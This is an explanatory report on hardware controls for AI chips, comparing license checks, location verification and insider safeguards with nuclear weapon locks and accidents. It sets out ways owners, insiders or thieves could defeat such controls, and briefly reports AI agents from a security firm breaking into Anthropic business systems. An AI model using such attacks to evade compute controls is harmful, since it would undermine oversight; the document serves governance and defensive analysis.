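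Ansari sees opposite weaknesses in the two main designs. An enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but it is a single point of failure. The blocks provide redundancy but have no barrier around them. The two designs can be used together, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the ways to protect the blocks.

Neither would be ready soon at the strength a treaty needs. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A government would need to know that cost before relying on the enclosures. Petrie and colleagues expect high physical security to take several years and accept that early versions may have to compromise on it. But they also wanted flexHEG hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of datacenter construction. If high physical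 security does take several years, the first version could meet that date only by relying heavily on seals, cameras and inspectors.

### Settling for evidence

Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence combined with inspections. For companies and well-funded private groups, breaking the lock should cost more than obeying the rules. For states, it is enough that an attack leaves traces inspectors would later find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not secretly divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It keeps accounts of the material, watches it with cameras and sends inspectors to examine it.

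This standard is much easier to meet. A tamper-evident seal probably doesn't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip, and it can go on equipment already in use. Researchers have shown that they could defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a datacenter's chips without anyone noticing. If someone has opened 1% of the enclosures and left visible damage, then by the sampling formula, inspectors who check 300 at random will probably find it.

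Avellar and Grunewald would ideally use the IAEA's tamper-proof cameras, but these are not on sale. They found an ordinary security camera that seemed suitable, although they could not confirm that it records the time and place in its images.

Inspectors could watch the datacenter's cables instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a cluster, which would compute a short fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data for any part of it, check that it matched the fingerprint, and have a secure facility test whether the work was allowed. The method needs no processor that both sides trust, and a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. An owner who had unlocked his chips would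 still struggle to send the results out through the tapped cables unnoticed. He could carry them out on a drive, though, so guards would have to search people too.

None of these measures would stop an unlocked chip from running. Petrie and Aarne reply that security only has to make the risks and effort of cheating outweigh the gains, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement whose surprise inspections made secret violations less worthwhile. The example supports the opposite conclusion, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program for years after joining it.

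The delay before discovery also does more harm with chips than with nuclear material. A state that diverts uranium or plutonium still has to make a weapon from it, which gives other countries some time to react, but an unlocked chip is useful immediately. At the speed assumed for the license calculation, 16,500 chips perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a week. If inspectors came every 13 weeks, an owner who broke the locks just after one visit could perform 13 times as many before the next. He could then copy the trained model elsewhere, and confiscating the chips would not get it back. Cameras and cable taps could shorten the delay, but only if someone was watching the results and could cut off the electricity.

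## Could the order be forged, replayed or blocked?

Breaking the license check inside a chip takes a laboratory. An attacker might find it easier to interfere with the chip's messages by forging a license, reusing an old one, or blocking an order.

Nuclear forces guard against false orders partly by using separate codes to authenticate an order and to unlock a weapon. In 1976 a House subcommittee asked how people down the chain of command know that an order comes from the president and not an impostor. Admiral Miller answered that they receive both the order and "an authentication that the order is valid". The codes the president carries only identify him and authenticate his orders. The military distributes the unlocking codes, called PAL codes, fairly widely, though not to individual weapon commanders, and holds the authorization codes much more closely.

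With this separation, an impostor who fooled a crew still could not unlock the weapon, and someone who had stolen only the unlock code could not convince an honest crew that the president had ordered an attack. The separation would not stop a thief who had both the weapon and its code, because that thief would not need a crew.

An operating license for an AI chip carries a signature that proves it is genuine, and the same license makes the chip run. No one checks whether the order makes sense before the chip acts on it.

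### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. But it can't show who used the key, or whether that person had the authority or a good reason to use it. A chip will carry out a genuine order even if officials gave it on false evidence.

To protect the signing key from theft, Petrie would keep it in hardware security modules, the sealed boxes that banks use, and require several parties to cooperate before anyone can use it. A module makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder who took over the computer connected to the module might be able to make it sign licenses without copying the key.

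A licensing authority that signs about 230,000 licenses per second can't keep its signing key off every network, which is the simplest way to protect a key. Nuclear codes can stay in a safe until someone needs them. But datacenters have much better communications than some nuclear forces. Extremely low frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines, carries about one bit per minute. At that rate, a typical 512-bit signature would take eight and a half hours to arrive.

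The damage from a forged message depends on the kind of control. A forged license lets chips run when they should be idle, while a forged stop order under command disablement could shut down an honest company's datacenter. General Power had a similar fear about missiles.

### Sending an old license again

An attacker who can't forge a license might reuse a genuine one. To prevent this, each security block generates a random number, called a nonce, for each license. An old license would work again only if a block generated a nonce that already had a license.

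A 128-bit nonce has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Petrie assumes that the authority has already issued about 36 trillion licenses, so the chance that a new nonce matches one of them is:

(36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ÷ (3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−25</sup>

Petrie's total contains a small error. It covers five years of licenses for a million chips, at two licenses per block per day. The listed 1,000 blocks per chip would give only 3.65 trillion licenses, while the 10,000 blocks that Petrie mentions elsewhere give 36.5 trillion. The difference has no practical effect, because even with the larger total, an owner who could make a block generate a billion nonces per second would wait about 300 million years, on average, for a match.

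This calculation assumes that the nonces are random. If a faulty generator could produce only 2<sup>45</sup> different values, or about 35 trillion, old licenses would exist for nearly two-thirds of them. Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are hard to verify and suggests combining several sources of randomness.

The blocks that use a counter instead of random numbers would avoid the problem. Their nonces would combine the block's identity number with a counter that goes up with every license. The block would record the count in antifuses, tiny connections that a circuit can make but not undo, so nobody could lower the count. About 2,000 antifuses per block would be enough for five years of daily licenses.

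Stop orders need protection against replay too. Otherwise someone who recorded a genuine stop order during a drill could send it again in a crisis.

### Blocking the message

A chip that receives no message can't distinguish between the authority sending nothing and somebody cutting the cable. An owner can therefore block an "off" message by disconnecting and shielding the chip. If the chip needs a current license to run, it still stops when the license expires, because blocking signals doesn't give the owner a new one.

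But a license that expires gives an outside enemy a reason to block messages. Someone who wanted to idle a rival's datacenter could attack the authority or the datacenter's connection to it. Petrie suggests using licenses that last for days and preparing backup routes, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. The attacker would then have to block every route until the licenses expired.

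American generals had a similar objection to PALs in 1962. A blocked approval usually does less harm with chips, because a datacenter can restart when the licenses arrive, while an army that can't use its weapons during an attack may not get another chance to use them.

If a datacenter has no outside network connection, a courier can bring licenses in on a drive, but someone must first carry the nonces out. Petrie puts the data at about 10 kilobytes and notes that operators may worry about leaks. With 10,000 blocks per chip and 16 bytes per nonce, the nonces would take up 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes for 100,000 chips. A guard couldn't check that data for stolen secrets, because well-encrypted secrets look just like random numbers.

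### Keys and algorithms fixed in silicon

The authority's public key is permanent in Petrie's main design, which makes it hard for anyone to substitute another after the chip leaves the factory. The algorithm is permanent too, which is a weakness, because nobody can change the circuit that checks signatures. Ansari points to the same weakness in existing security hardware, where the owner has to replace the chip when engineers retire a cryptographic method built into it.

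The public key is not secret, so the lock depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from it. Anyone who did could sign licenses for every chip that uses that public key, without opening a chip or bribing an official.

Progress on this kind of problem can be abrupt. RSA, an older signature method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to make it. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 768 bits for almost ten years. One team then reached 795 bits in December 2019 and 829 in February 2020, using improved versions of the open-source program CADO-NFS.

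These records do not directly weaken Petrie's main design, because it uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which relies on a different mathematical problem. But they show that a record can stand for years and then suddenly be broken, in this case partly through better software. If a company finished a chip design in 2028, sold the chip until 2030 and its customers used it for five years, the algorithm would have to stay secure until 2035.

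A sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and ECDSA. When Petrie wrote, experts were still reviewing the public-key methods meant to resist such a machine. That is one reason Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip. But each time a method was broken, every chip already sold would permanently lose one layer of protection.

The United States owns its nuclear weapons, so it can change the codes in their locks or send a weapon back to the plant for a new lock. To replace a license check built into the hardware, a chip authority would have to persuade thousands of owners to give up working chips. If the check were in firmware, the authority could update the algorithm remotely, but anyone who gained control of the updates could remove the lock.

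### Checking where a chip is

Even a genuine, new license that arrives on time could go to a smuggler if the authority doesn't know the chips have moved, and a single inspection may not reveal the move. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local datacenter to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

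Satellite positioning is a poor way to track chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake GPS signals, and that the real ones often can't get through a datacenter's walls. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random challenge.

2. The chip signs the challenge with its own private key and sends it back.

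3. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending and receiving.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 300 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server:

300 × 1 ÷ 2 = 150 kilometers

Light travels more slowly in optical fiber, at about 200 kilometers per millisecond according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, which would put the chip within 100 kilometers. But part of the route could be a faster radio link, so a cautious verifier would use the 150-kilometer limit. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign adds another 150 kilometers.

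The test can show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. An owner can delay an answer, but he can't make it travel faster than light. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) notes that internet delays are not directly proportional to distance, so an honest owner's answer may also be late. A slow answer could come from a smuggled chip or from a roundabout cable route.

Estimating a chip's location from its response time is often good enough for export control. A round trip of 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would put the chip within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply would justify sending an inspector but would be weak evidence for shutting down a datacenter.

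The method is also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari rates their plan as near-term and reports that it needs several dozen landmark servers.

For comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. At those prices, $1 million would buy only 20 to 28 chips.

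The Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). That is optimistic as a firm limit, because it would require a round trip of about half a millisecond, and therefore a server within 80 kilometers of the chip and a nearly direct connection. Several dozen servers could not provide that worldwide. Combining measurements from several servers can give a more accurate estimate, but a dishonest owner could distort it by delaying some of the chip's replies.

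The most serious weakness is the chip's private key. The timing shows the distance to the device that signed the answer, and the verifier assumes that this device is the chip. If someone extracted the key, another machine near the server could use it to answer while the chip was in a different country. Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying GPUs by quirks of their hardware instead of by stored keys.

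The servers' operators could also be dishonest, which would matter under a treaty, where each side might suspect the other's measurements. *BFT-PoLoc* is a protocol designed to tolerate some dishonest servers, and it reports the largest uncertainty in all directions.

### What Nvidia has deployed

By late 2026 the argument was more about who would have to use location checks than about whether they were possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) attributes his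 account to MIT Technology Review and says Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service to help datacenter operators monitor their GPUs. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes a company official as saying that communication delays would give a sense of a chip's location, about as well as other internet services can. This falls far short of a method that could withstand an owner trying to deceive the system.

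According to a later technical introduction from Nvidia, the operator installs a program on each server to send measurements to Nvidia. GPUs in the two newest families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also sign evidence of their identity and firmware, which Nvidia checks daily or on request. The older Hopper family, which includes the H100, can use the service but not the signed checks. The introduction does not mention measuring delays.

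The November 30 requirement that cloud companies outside the United States use the tool went further than Nvidia had gone before. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report describing the change as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The records will help the Commerce Department audit where the chips are, and Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

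The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024 alone. Smugglers have no reason to install it, so the requirement helps mainly by making missing chips easier to notice. For datacenters with no network connection, the Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits instead.

Fleet Intelligence can't turn a chip off, because the program on the server only reads data. Brass and Aarne describe a stronger version, "region locking", which disables a chip whose location the system can't verify. A smuggler who blocked the checks would lose the use of the chip, but so might an honest owner whose internet traffic took a longer route after a cable broke.

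## What stops insiders from defeating or misusing it?

A smuggler has to break the license check or deceive the licensing authority, but insiders may have an easier way. An employee of the authority could issue a real license to the wrong chip, and an engineer at the chip company could weaken the check before any chips ship. The American military has guarded nuclear weapons against its own people for decades, but it has been slow to install locks, and one of its commands apparently left its locks open for years.

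### Locks the services did not want

The generals dropped much of their opposition to PALs once they saw that they could disperse locked weapons more freely, but installing the locks took far longer than the two years Kennedy's planners had allowed. In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. According to *At the Abyss*, a memoir by the former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, the defense secretary then learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons. The military needed two more years to finish installing the locks.

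Many of the locks were also old. Stein and Feaver report that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981.

The Navy relied on crews instead of coded locks to control its submarine missiles until about 1997. A launch required several different keys and the participation of most of the crew. This is a strong defense against one disturbed officer, but a weaker one against a captain who convinces his crew that a false launch order is genuine.

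The military services were more willing to accept locks that gave them something in return. An army in Germany benefited if locks let it disperse its weapons, but submarines were already dispersed, so the navy had less to gain. Chip companies may likewise be more willing to build in a lock if governments let them sell locked chips in countries where sales are now restricted.

### Eight zeros

The best-known dispute over nuclear codes concerns the Minuteman, the land-based missile that the United States first deployed in 1962. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading researcher on nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he describes asking Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, about the locks on these missiles. McNamara said he had personally made sure the Air Force installed them. Blair told him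 that the Air Force had done so, but that everyone knew the combination because the Strategic Air Command had set it to eight zeros. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

Blair called these locks PALs in 2004, which has caused some confusion. Blair (2015) later identified the device as the launch enable panel in the underground launch control centers. A crew had to use the panel to unlock its missiles electronically before turning the launch keys. The panel therefore restrained the crew and was not a lock inside the warhead.

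The difference matters because the warhead on a missile may itself be unlocked. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that technicians unlock the PALs on warheads for silo and submarine missiles before mounting the warheads. The PAL protects the warhead in storage and transit, but once the warhead is on the missile, the codes that matter are the ones the crew needs for a launch.

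The Air Force denied the story when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair replied with the Air Force's own documents. The June 1973 technical manual shows the panel's code dials set to 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977 describes a program to remove the launch enable code from the control centers. New panels would unlock the missiles only after the crew entered a code that arrived with the launch order.

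The Air Force's denial may be true in a narrow sense. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, so the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials. Even then, the denial would fail on the main point, because the command's own history confirms that, until the change, the control centers contained the code that was supposed to restrain the people inside them.

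Blair thought the command had worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with an authorized one. He had pressed the Air Force to activate the locks since leaving it in 1974, arguing that terrorists might seize a control center. According to the command's history, however, the change came about because the command wanted to save money by having fewer missile crews. The crews would then be on duty more often and would need to take turns sleeping. While one officer slept, the other would be alone with the launch equipment, so the command needed a lock to replace the safeguard of having a second officer awake.

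A licensing authority for AI chips could undo its own lock just as quietly. If companies complained about delays, officials might set the authority's computers to approve every request. The signatures would be valid and the chips would check them correctly, so a minister could believe the control was working, as McNamara did. An auditor could detect this by submitting requests that the authority should refuse, such as requests from chips reported stolen.

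### Two people, and the checks on each of them

The two-person rule is the main human control on nuclear weapons. Air Force doctrine, which the Department of Defense updated in 2020, requires both people to know the task and the safety rules. Someone who doesn't understand the work can't spot a wrong step. Banks had this problem with the engineers who repaired their security modules.

Both people must also belong to a reliability program. The Department of Defense describes one program for the military and another for the Department of Energy, which builds the weapons. Before a candidate starts work, investigators look into his background for a security clearance, medical staff assess his fitness, and officials check his personnel file and qualifications. He also has an interview, partly so that he can disclose anything that might count against him. One certifying official then decides whether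 he is reliable enough for the job.

The checks continue afterward, because a person who was reliable when hired may later fall into debt, become ill or come to hate their employer. Supervisors evaluate staff periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. The programs cover anyone who handles nuclear components or finished weapons. Anyone outside the programs needs an escort to go near a weapon.

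Screening reduces the number of untrustworthy people, and under the two-person rule, anyone who gets through still needs a partner. But both depend on people following the rules. Blair says that missile crews were sleeping on duty long before the Air Force allowed it, and that the Air Force ignored this. He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list includes mechanical failures as well as intentional violations of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of misconduct.

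Neither control does much to restrain a commander. Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power at the Strategic Air Command and used to worry that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. Two lieutenants watching each other would not have stopped a launch order that seemed to come from the proper authority, but requiring a code held by someone above Power could have.

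The Soviet Union relied more heavily on surveillance. When the United States first offered the Soviets information about PALs, in 1971, they were not interested. Reed describes their system as "people watching people who watched still other people", although a former Soviet general has implied that they also had technical controls at some point.

### How many people should have the code?

Another way to restrain insiders is to give each only part of the secret. Splitting the four-digit combination of an early mechanical lock between two people kept either from opening it immediately, but left each with only 100 combinations to try instead of 10,000. Modern methods for splitting a secret avoid this weakness, because someone with too few pieces knows no more about the secret than an outsider does.

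Deciding how many people and places should have the codes is harder. Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, wrote in 1987 that control suffers if too many places hold the codes, but if too few do, an enemy might destroy them all and leave the weapons locked. He wrote that the planners gave survival high priority. Some Air Force bases therefore keep PAL codes on hand, apparently in encrypted form, and the codes are among the first things staff must destroy in an emergency.

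Even a secret that only one person carries can be lost. In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver recounts that President Carter's authentication codes went to the dry cleaners in his clothes. After the attempt on President Reagan's life, the FBI took his codes from the hospital along with his clothing, though neither president's codes could have unlocked a weapon.

The conflict between secrecy and survival would be worst after a nuclear war began. *Right of Launch* imagines a president who orders a small strike while leaving the White House by helicopter. A selective unlock code would let crews fire only the chosen missiles. But if the president feared losing contact, he might also release the universal code, which would go to every launch crew and command post and let them fire everything. Ten people control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two of their "votes" are enough to launch.

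Blair and colleagues point out that the president could not quickly revoke the universal code. The National Security Agency would have to issue new codes, and couriers would have to carry them and the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a missile base often takes a full day, and some submarines might need days or weeks to reach port. Blair and colleagues are analyzing how the system would behave, not describing an actual event, but one of them had worked as a nuclear weapon safety engineer.

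Operating licenses have an advantage over nuclear codes because they expire. If an authority issued too many licenses during an emergency, nobody would have to collect them. The key that signs the licenses doesn't expire, however, so it needs much stronger protection than any single license.

### Who could unlock the chips from inside?

Petrie's paper on security blocks leaves open how an authority would decide which chips to approve, but the design does imply who the insiders would be. The table lists what one dishonest person in each position might do if nobody was checking:

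| Insider | Possible harm | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with access to the signing keys | Licensing chips that should be idle, or refusing honest users | Several people must cooperate to use a key |
| Firmware engineers | Weakening the license check in an update | A second engineer reviews and signs each update |
| Designers at the chip company or its suppliers | Leaving a route through the chip that no security block controls | Independent audit of the final design |
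| Factory staff | Altering the circuits during production | Dismantling and examining a sample of chips |

The safeguard for firmware is to apply the two-person rule to software, which works only if the second engineer actually reads the code. This safeguard matters most where the license check is in firmware.

Suppliers are on the list because chip companies buy parts of their designs from other firms. Petrie mentions this as an advantage, since designers who already combine ready-made circuits could add security blocks as routine work. But buying designs from other firms also means that people at several companies could affect the lock, so an auditor would have to check that several security blocks control every path that data or calculations can take through the chip.

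Insiders could also use the blocks against the chip's owner. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use them to stop legitimate work, leak data or secretly change the results of a calculation. This requirement resembles the Department of Energy's rule against "denial of authorized use". A hidden command that disabled a rival's chips would be very valuable to a government, so intelligence agencies have a reason to recruit people at the designer and the factory.

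Screening all these people would be harder than screening a missile crew. A government could put a few dozen key holders through something like the nuclear reliability programs. But there are many more designers and factory workers, and they work for private companies in several countries, so inspecting what they make is probably more realistic than screening them.

### If someone steals the signing key

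A dishonest official who licensed one batch of smuggled chips would cause limited harm, and the authority's records might expose him. Stealing the private key would be more serious, because the thief could produce unlimited valid licenses without contacting the authority again. The authority might not notice for years. Its best clue would be chips that were clearly running although it had issued no licenses for them.

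Besides keeping the keys in hardware security modules, Petrie would strictly control who can enter the buildings that hold them.

Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key only if the batches were fairly small. If a company made a million chips in ten equal batches, a thief who stole one key could still unlock 100,000 chips. To keep the number below 10,000, as Petrie's security goal requires, the company would need more than 100 batches. The authority would also have to store the keys separately, because a thief who got into a room holding all of them could steal them all.

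Two incidents in October 2026 give some idea of how well leading AI companies now protect their secrets. On October 9, federal agents arrested an engineer at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors say he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter, and that OpenAI staff found it about two days later.

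The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. OpenAI then added one, which the FBI says filmed the engineer entering and checking behind the television. The company fired him and, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

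He pleaded not guilty to the single charge of intercepting spoken communications, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). A judge later released him on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors asked the court to revoke, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, an employee was able to enter a sensitive room more than once without permission. An escort rule like the one for nuclear weapons is meant to prevent that. The company caught the problem quickly. But the case involved conversations, and a signing key in a guarded module should be much harder to steal.

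The other incident began outside the company. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found ways into the sales, personnel and IT systems of Anthropic, another leading AI developer, in less than 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its AI, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

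The intrusion shows how an outsider can gain an insider's access without needing a dishonest employee, so a reliability program would not have helped. It doesn't show that Cathedral could have stolen a signing key, because business systems usually have weaker protection than a company's most valuable secrets.

### Three signatures out of five

Petrie's remaining defense against key theft is a quorum. Suppose there are five key holders and a license needs signatures from any three. Suppose also that each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, whether through a bribe, a threat or an intruder in his computer. There are 10 ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is:

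10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.0011

Adding the much smaller chances that four or all five key holders are corrupt gives a total of about 0.12%. With a single key holder, the chance would be 5%.

The quorum also has to work when some holders are away. If each has a 10% chance of being unreachable, the authority can't issue a license when three or more are unreachable at once:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086

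That is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Requiring more signatures makes corruption less likely to succeed but delay more likely:

| Signatures needed from five holders | Chance that enough are corrupt to issue a license | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Cotter described the same conflict for nuclear codes. Requiring three of the five holders to sign is a reasonable compromise, and it also prevents one or two holders from extorting an honest company by refusing to sign.

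These figures all assume that the holders are independent, meaning that if one is corrupt or absent, the others are no more likely to be. In practice they might use the same brand of security module or buy software from the same supplier, as many companies do. A 1% chance that a single flaw exposed all five would raise the risk of a corrupt quorum from about 0.1% to about 1.1%. The holders should therefore use different equipment and software, and no one person should administer more than one holder's system. If governments held the keys, allies might also act together.

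No human could review each license at about 230,000 signatures per second, so the key holders would have to approve a list of chips and leave the signing to their computers. If all five computers took the list from one central database, anyone who could edit the database would in effect control all five signatures. To prevent this, each holder would need to keep a separate copy of the list, and three of them would have to approve any change to it.

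## How could it go off by accident?

A control can also fail without anyone misusing it. The United States sets numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, but Petrie's design for AI chips has no such limit for accidental shutdowns.

### One in a billion

The Department of Defense defines a nuclear detonation as a release of more nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT would produce. Until a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a detonation must be no more than:

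- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions such as storage and transport;
- one in a million per accident, such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike.

After an accident, the weapon has to fail safely, even if that means it no longer works. Engineers therefore rely mostly on passive protection, which works even if nobody is there to act.

Weapon designers put the parts essential to detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The only ways through are gateways called stronglinks. A stronglink opens when it receives its unique signal, a pattern of long and short electrical pulses that lightning or static is extremely unlikely to produce. Any other pattern makes it lock in the safe position. The unique signal protects only against accidents, and stopping thieves is left to the separate PAL code.

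A severe fire could eventually destroy the barrier. Engineers therefore add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails under fairly low heat or force. Ideally it sits beside the stronglink, so that the same fire reaches both and ruins the weaklink first.

Each weapon has two stronglinks with different patterns. A person must enter one pattern, which the weapon does not store, and the other usually depends on the weapon sensing its expected flight. If each stronglink failed in one accident in a thousand, both would fail in one in a million:

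0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Like the calculation for security blocks, this assumes that the failures are independent.

### Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013).

The crew had left both bombs on "safe". *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a declassified review of what happened next. Each bomb had a safety pin that the crew could pull out with a cord from the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the pin from one bomb. That bomb went through its normal sequence, opening its parachute as it fell and sending a firing signal when it hit the ground. The only remaining safeguard was the crew's cockpit switch, which was still on "safe".

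Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), he found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. In an internal film that Wellerstein describes, Sandia engineers say that switches of this type had operated inadvertently in about 30 other incidents.

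The other bomb's parachute did not open, so the bomb never completed its arming sequence. But the impact turned its switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The same kind of switch had kept the first bomb from detonating. The impact also damaged the switch's contacts, so the second bomb could not have detonated.

The first bomb's safeguards were much less independent than they had seemed, though one could say the design worked because one of them held. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to detonate. At Goldsboro, once the pin was out, the fall itself caused most of the remaining steps.

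After several more accidents, a review in the late 1960s set a limit of one in a million per year on the chance of an accidental detonation across the whole arsenal of 10,000 or more weapons. But in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate the risk at all for some accidents, and they identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. Checking a one-in-a-million limit by experiment would mean crashing far too many bombs, so confidence in it has to come from analyzing the design.

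### When "off" does the harm

Nuclear engineers can use weaklinks because a ruined weapon is safe, at least in peacetime. A datacenter may have no equivalent safe state. A day's shutdown mostly costs money if a company is only training a model there, but it can hurt the public if hospitals and government offices depend on the datacenter. A dead man's switch makes accidental shutdowns more likely, because almost any failure between the authority and the chip triggers one.

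A fire at a South Korean government datacenter in Daejeon in September 2025 shows how much can depend on one building. According to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, 647 government systems went offline at once, including the emergency call system. The fire destroyed 96 of them. Staff shut down the other 551, or 85%, to protect them from heat, which was probably sensible. On the thirteenth day, only 25.8% of the 647 systems were working again, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025).

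Turning machines back on can also do damage. In May 2017 an engineer disconnected a power supply at a British Airways datacenter near Heathrow, and the airline grounded at least 75,000 passengers (Weiss and Katz, *British Airways*, 2017). Fortune's *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017) attributes the collapse to a power surge. The airline said the power had come back in an uncontrolled way and knocked out its systems, according to IT Pro's *British Airways sues data centre supplier for 2017 outage*. The head of the airline's parent company put the cost at up to £58 million.

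Chips with security blocks would also need new licenses after a power cut. A datacenter with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need a billion of them. An authority that could sign 230,000 per second would take:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 230,000 ≈ 4,300 seconds, or 72 minutes

If a fault made a million chips restart, the authority would need about 12 hours to relicense them, and could issue no other licenses in that time. By Petrie's estimate, ordinary traffic already uses the entire licensing rate, so the authority would need a lot of spare capacity just for restarts.

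### An approval that nobody renewed

Phone networks have already had failures much like a lapsed license. The networks use certificates, signed digital documents with an expiry date, to determine which software and equipment to trust. On December 6, 2018, the British network O2 lost its mobile data services at 4:30 a.m. Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage* traces the fault to an expired certificate in software from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker.

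An expired Ericsson certificate cut off service to about 32 million British subscribers and tens of millions of SoftBank customers in Japan, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. Nobody had attacked the network or decided to turn it off. Computer Weekly reports that the outage lasted about a day and also affected London's transport authority and some National Health Service trusts.

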